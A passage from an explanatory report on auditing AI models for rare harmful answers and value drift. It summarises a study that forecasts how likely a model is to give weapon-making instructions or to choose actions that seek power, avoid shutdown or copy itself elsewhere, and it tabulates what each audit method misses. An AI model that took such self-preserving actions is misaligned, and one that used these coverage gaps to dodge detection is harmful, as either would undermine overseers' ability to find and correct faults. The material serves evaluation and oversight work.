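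| Number of cases | Exponent | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities.

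Another of their experiments comes closer to moral verdicts. Under varied system prompts, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy the model elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of this bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points for questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad action more likely than not. Forecasts are most useful for those questions, because an ordinary test would have found nothing.

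The researchers never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that users' queries would resemble the test queries. The method also needs very small probabilities, which they mostly read directly from the model. Measuring a probability of 0.01% by running the model repeatedly would take tens of thousands of runs per case, so an outside auditor who can't see the model's probabilities could realistically make such forecasts only for more common answers.

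Value drift raises a further problem because the forecast depends on probabilities that rise gradually, and some verdicts change abruptly. The animal model always gives the same verdict on the same case, so its probability of a reversal is either 0 or 1. If a test included no case from N = 3 to N = 10, every measured probability would be zero, leaving no trend to extend. The auditor also has to name the verdict in advance, so forecasting is better suited to a few unacceptable answers than to reversals nobody anticipated.

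### Comparing the methods

The coverage claims in the table refer to different populations, so an auditor can't add them up. The table gives the effort each method requires as the number of answers from the tested models and, where it matters, people's time.

| Method | What it samples | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Coverage claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Variants of chosen seed cases | Flips between versions of a case | Changed verdicts that are stable; cases unlike the seeds | About a dozen texts per seed, each run several times; people check the edits | Flip rate for each kind of edit, close to the seeds |
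| Logical checks | Pairs and groups of related cases | Cycles and contradictions | Coherent changes in values | 42 answers to compare seven acts in both orders | How often verdicts break a stated rule in the groups tested |
| Anchors extended by dominance | Unlisted cases at least as clear as an anchor | Reversals of settled verdicts | Close calls | Few answers, but people approve every step | All cases within reach, if every step is sound |
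| Generated dilemmas given to both versions | Combinations from a list | Reversals on the listed kinds of case | Values missing from the list; cases the generator rarely writes | Writing and screening, then at least four answers per case | Share of the list, with a reversal rate for it |
| Guided search | Cases chosen using earlier answers | Rare or extreme reversals | How common they are; regions its score doesn't lead to | Often 20 answers per candidate, for many candidates | A reversal exists |
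| Version comparison on real requests | Random requests, in proportion to use | Common reversals, including coherent changes | Most reversals much rarer than 1 in n; faults both versions share | At least four answers per case, plus retests | Reversal rate in expected use, with a margin of error |
| Good–Turing estimate | Random cases, with reversals sorted into kinds | The chance that the next case shows a new kind | What the new kinds are and how much harm they do | No extra answers, but someone sorts the reversals | Estimated share of use that would show an unseen kind |
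| Forecasting | Random cases, with a probability measured for each | The growing risk of a named answer | Abrupt changes; answers nobody named | A hundred or more runs per case, or access to the model's probabilities | Highest probability to expect in a larger sample of the same kind |
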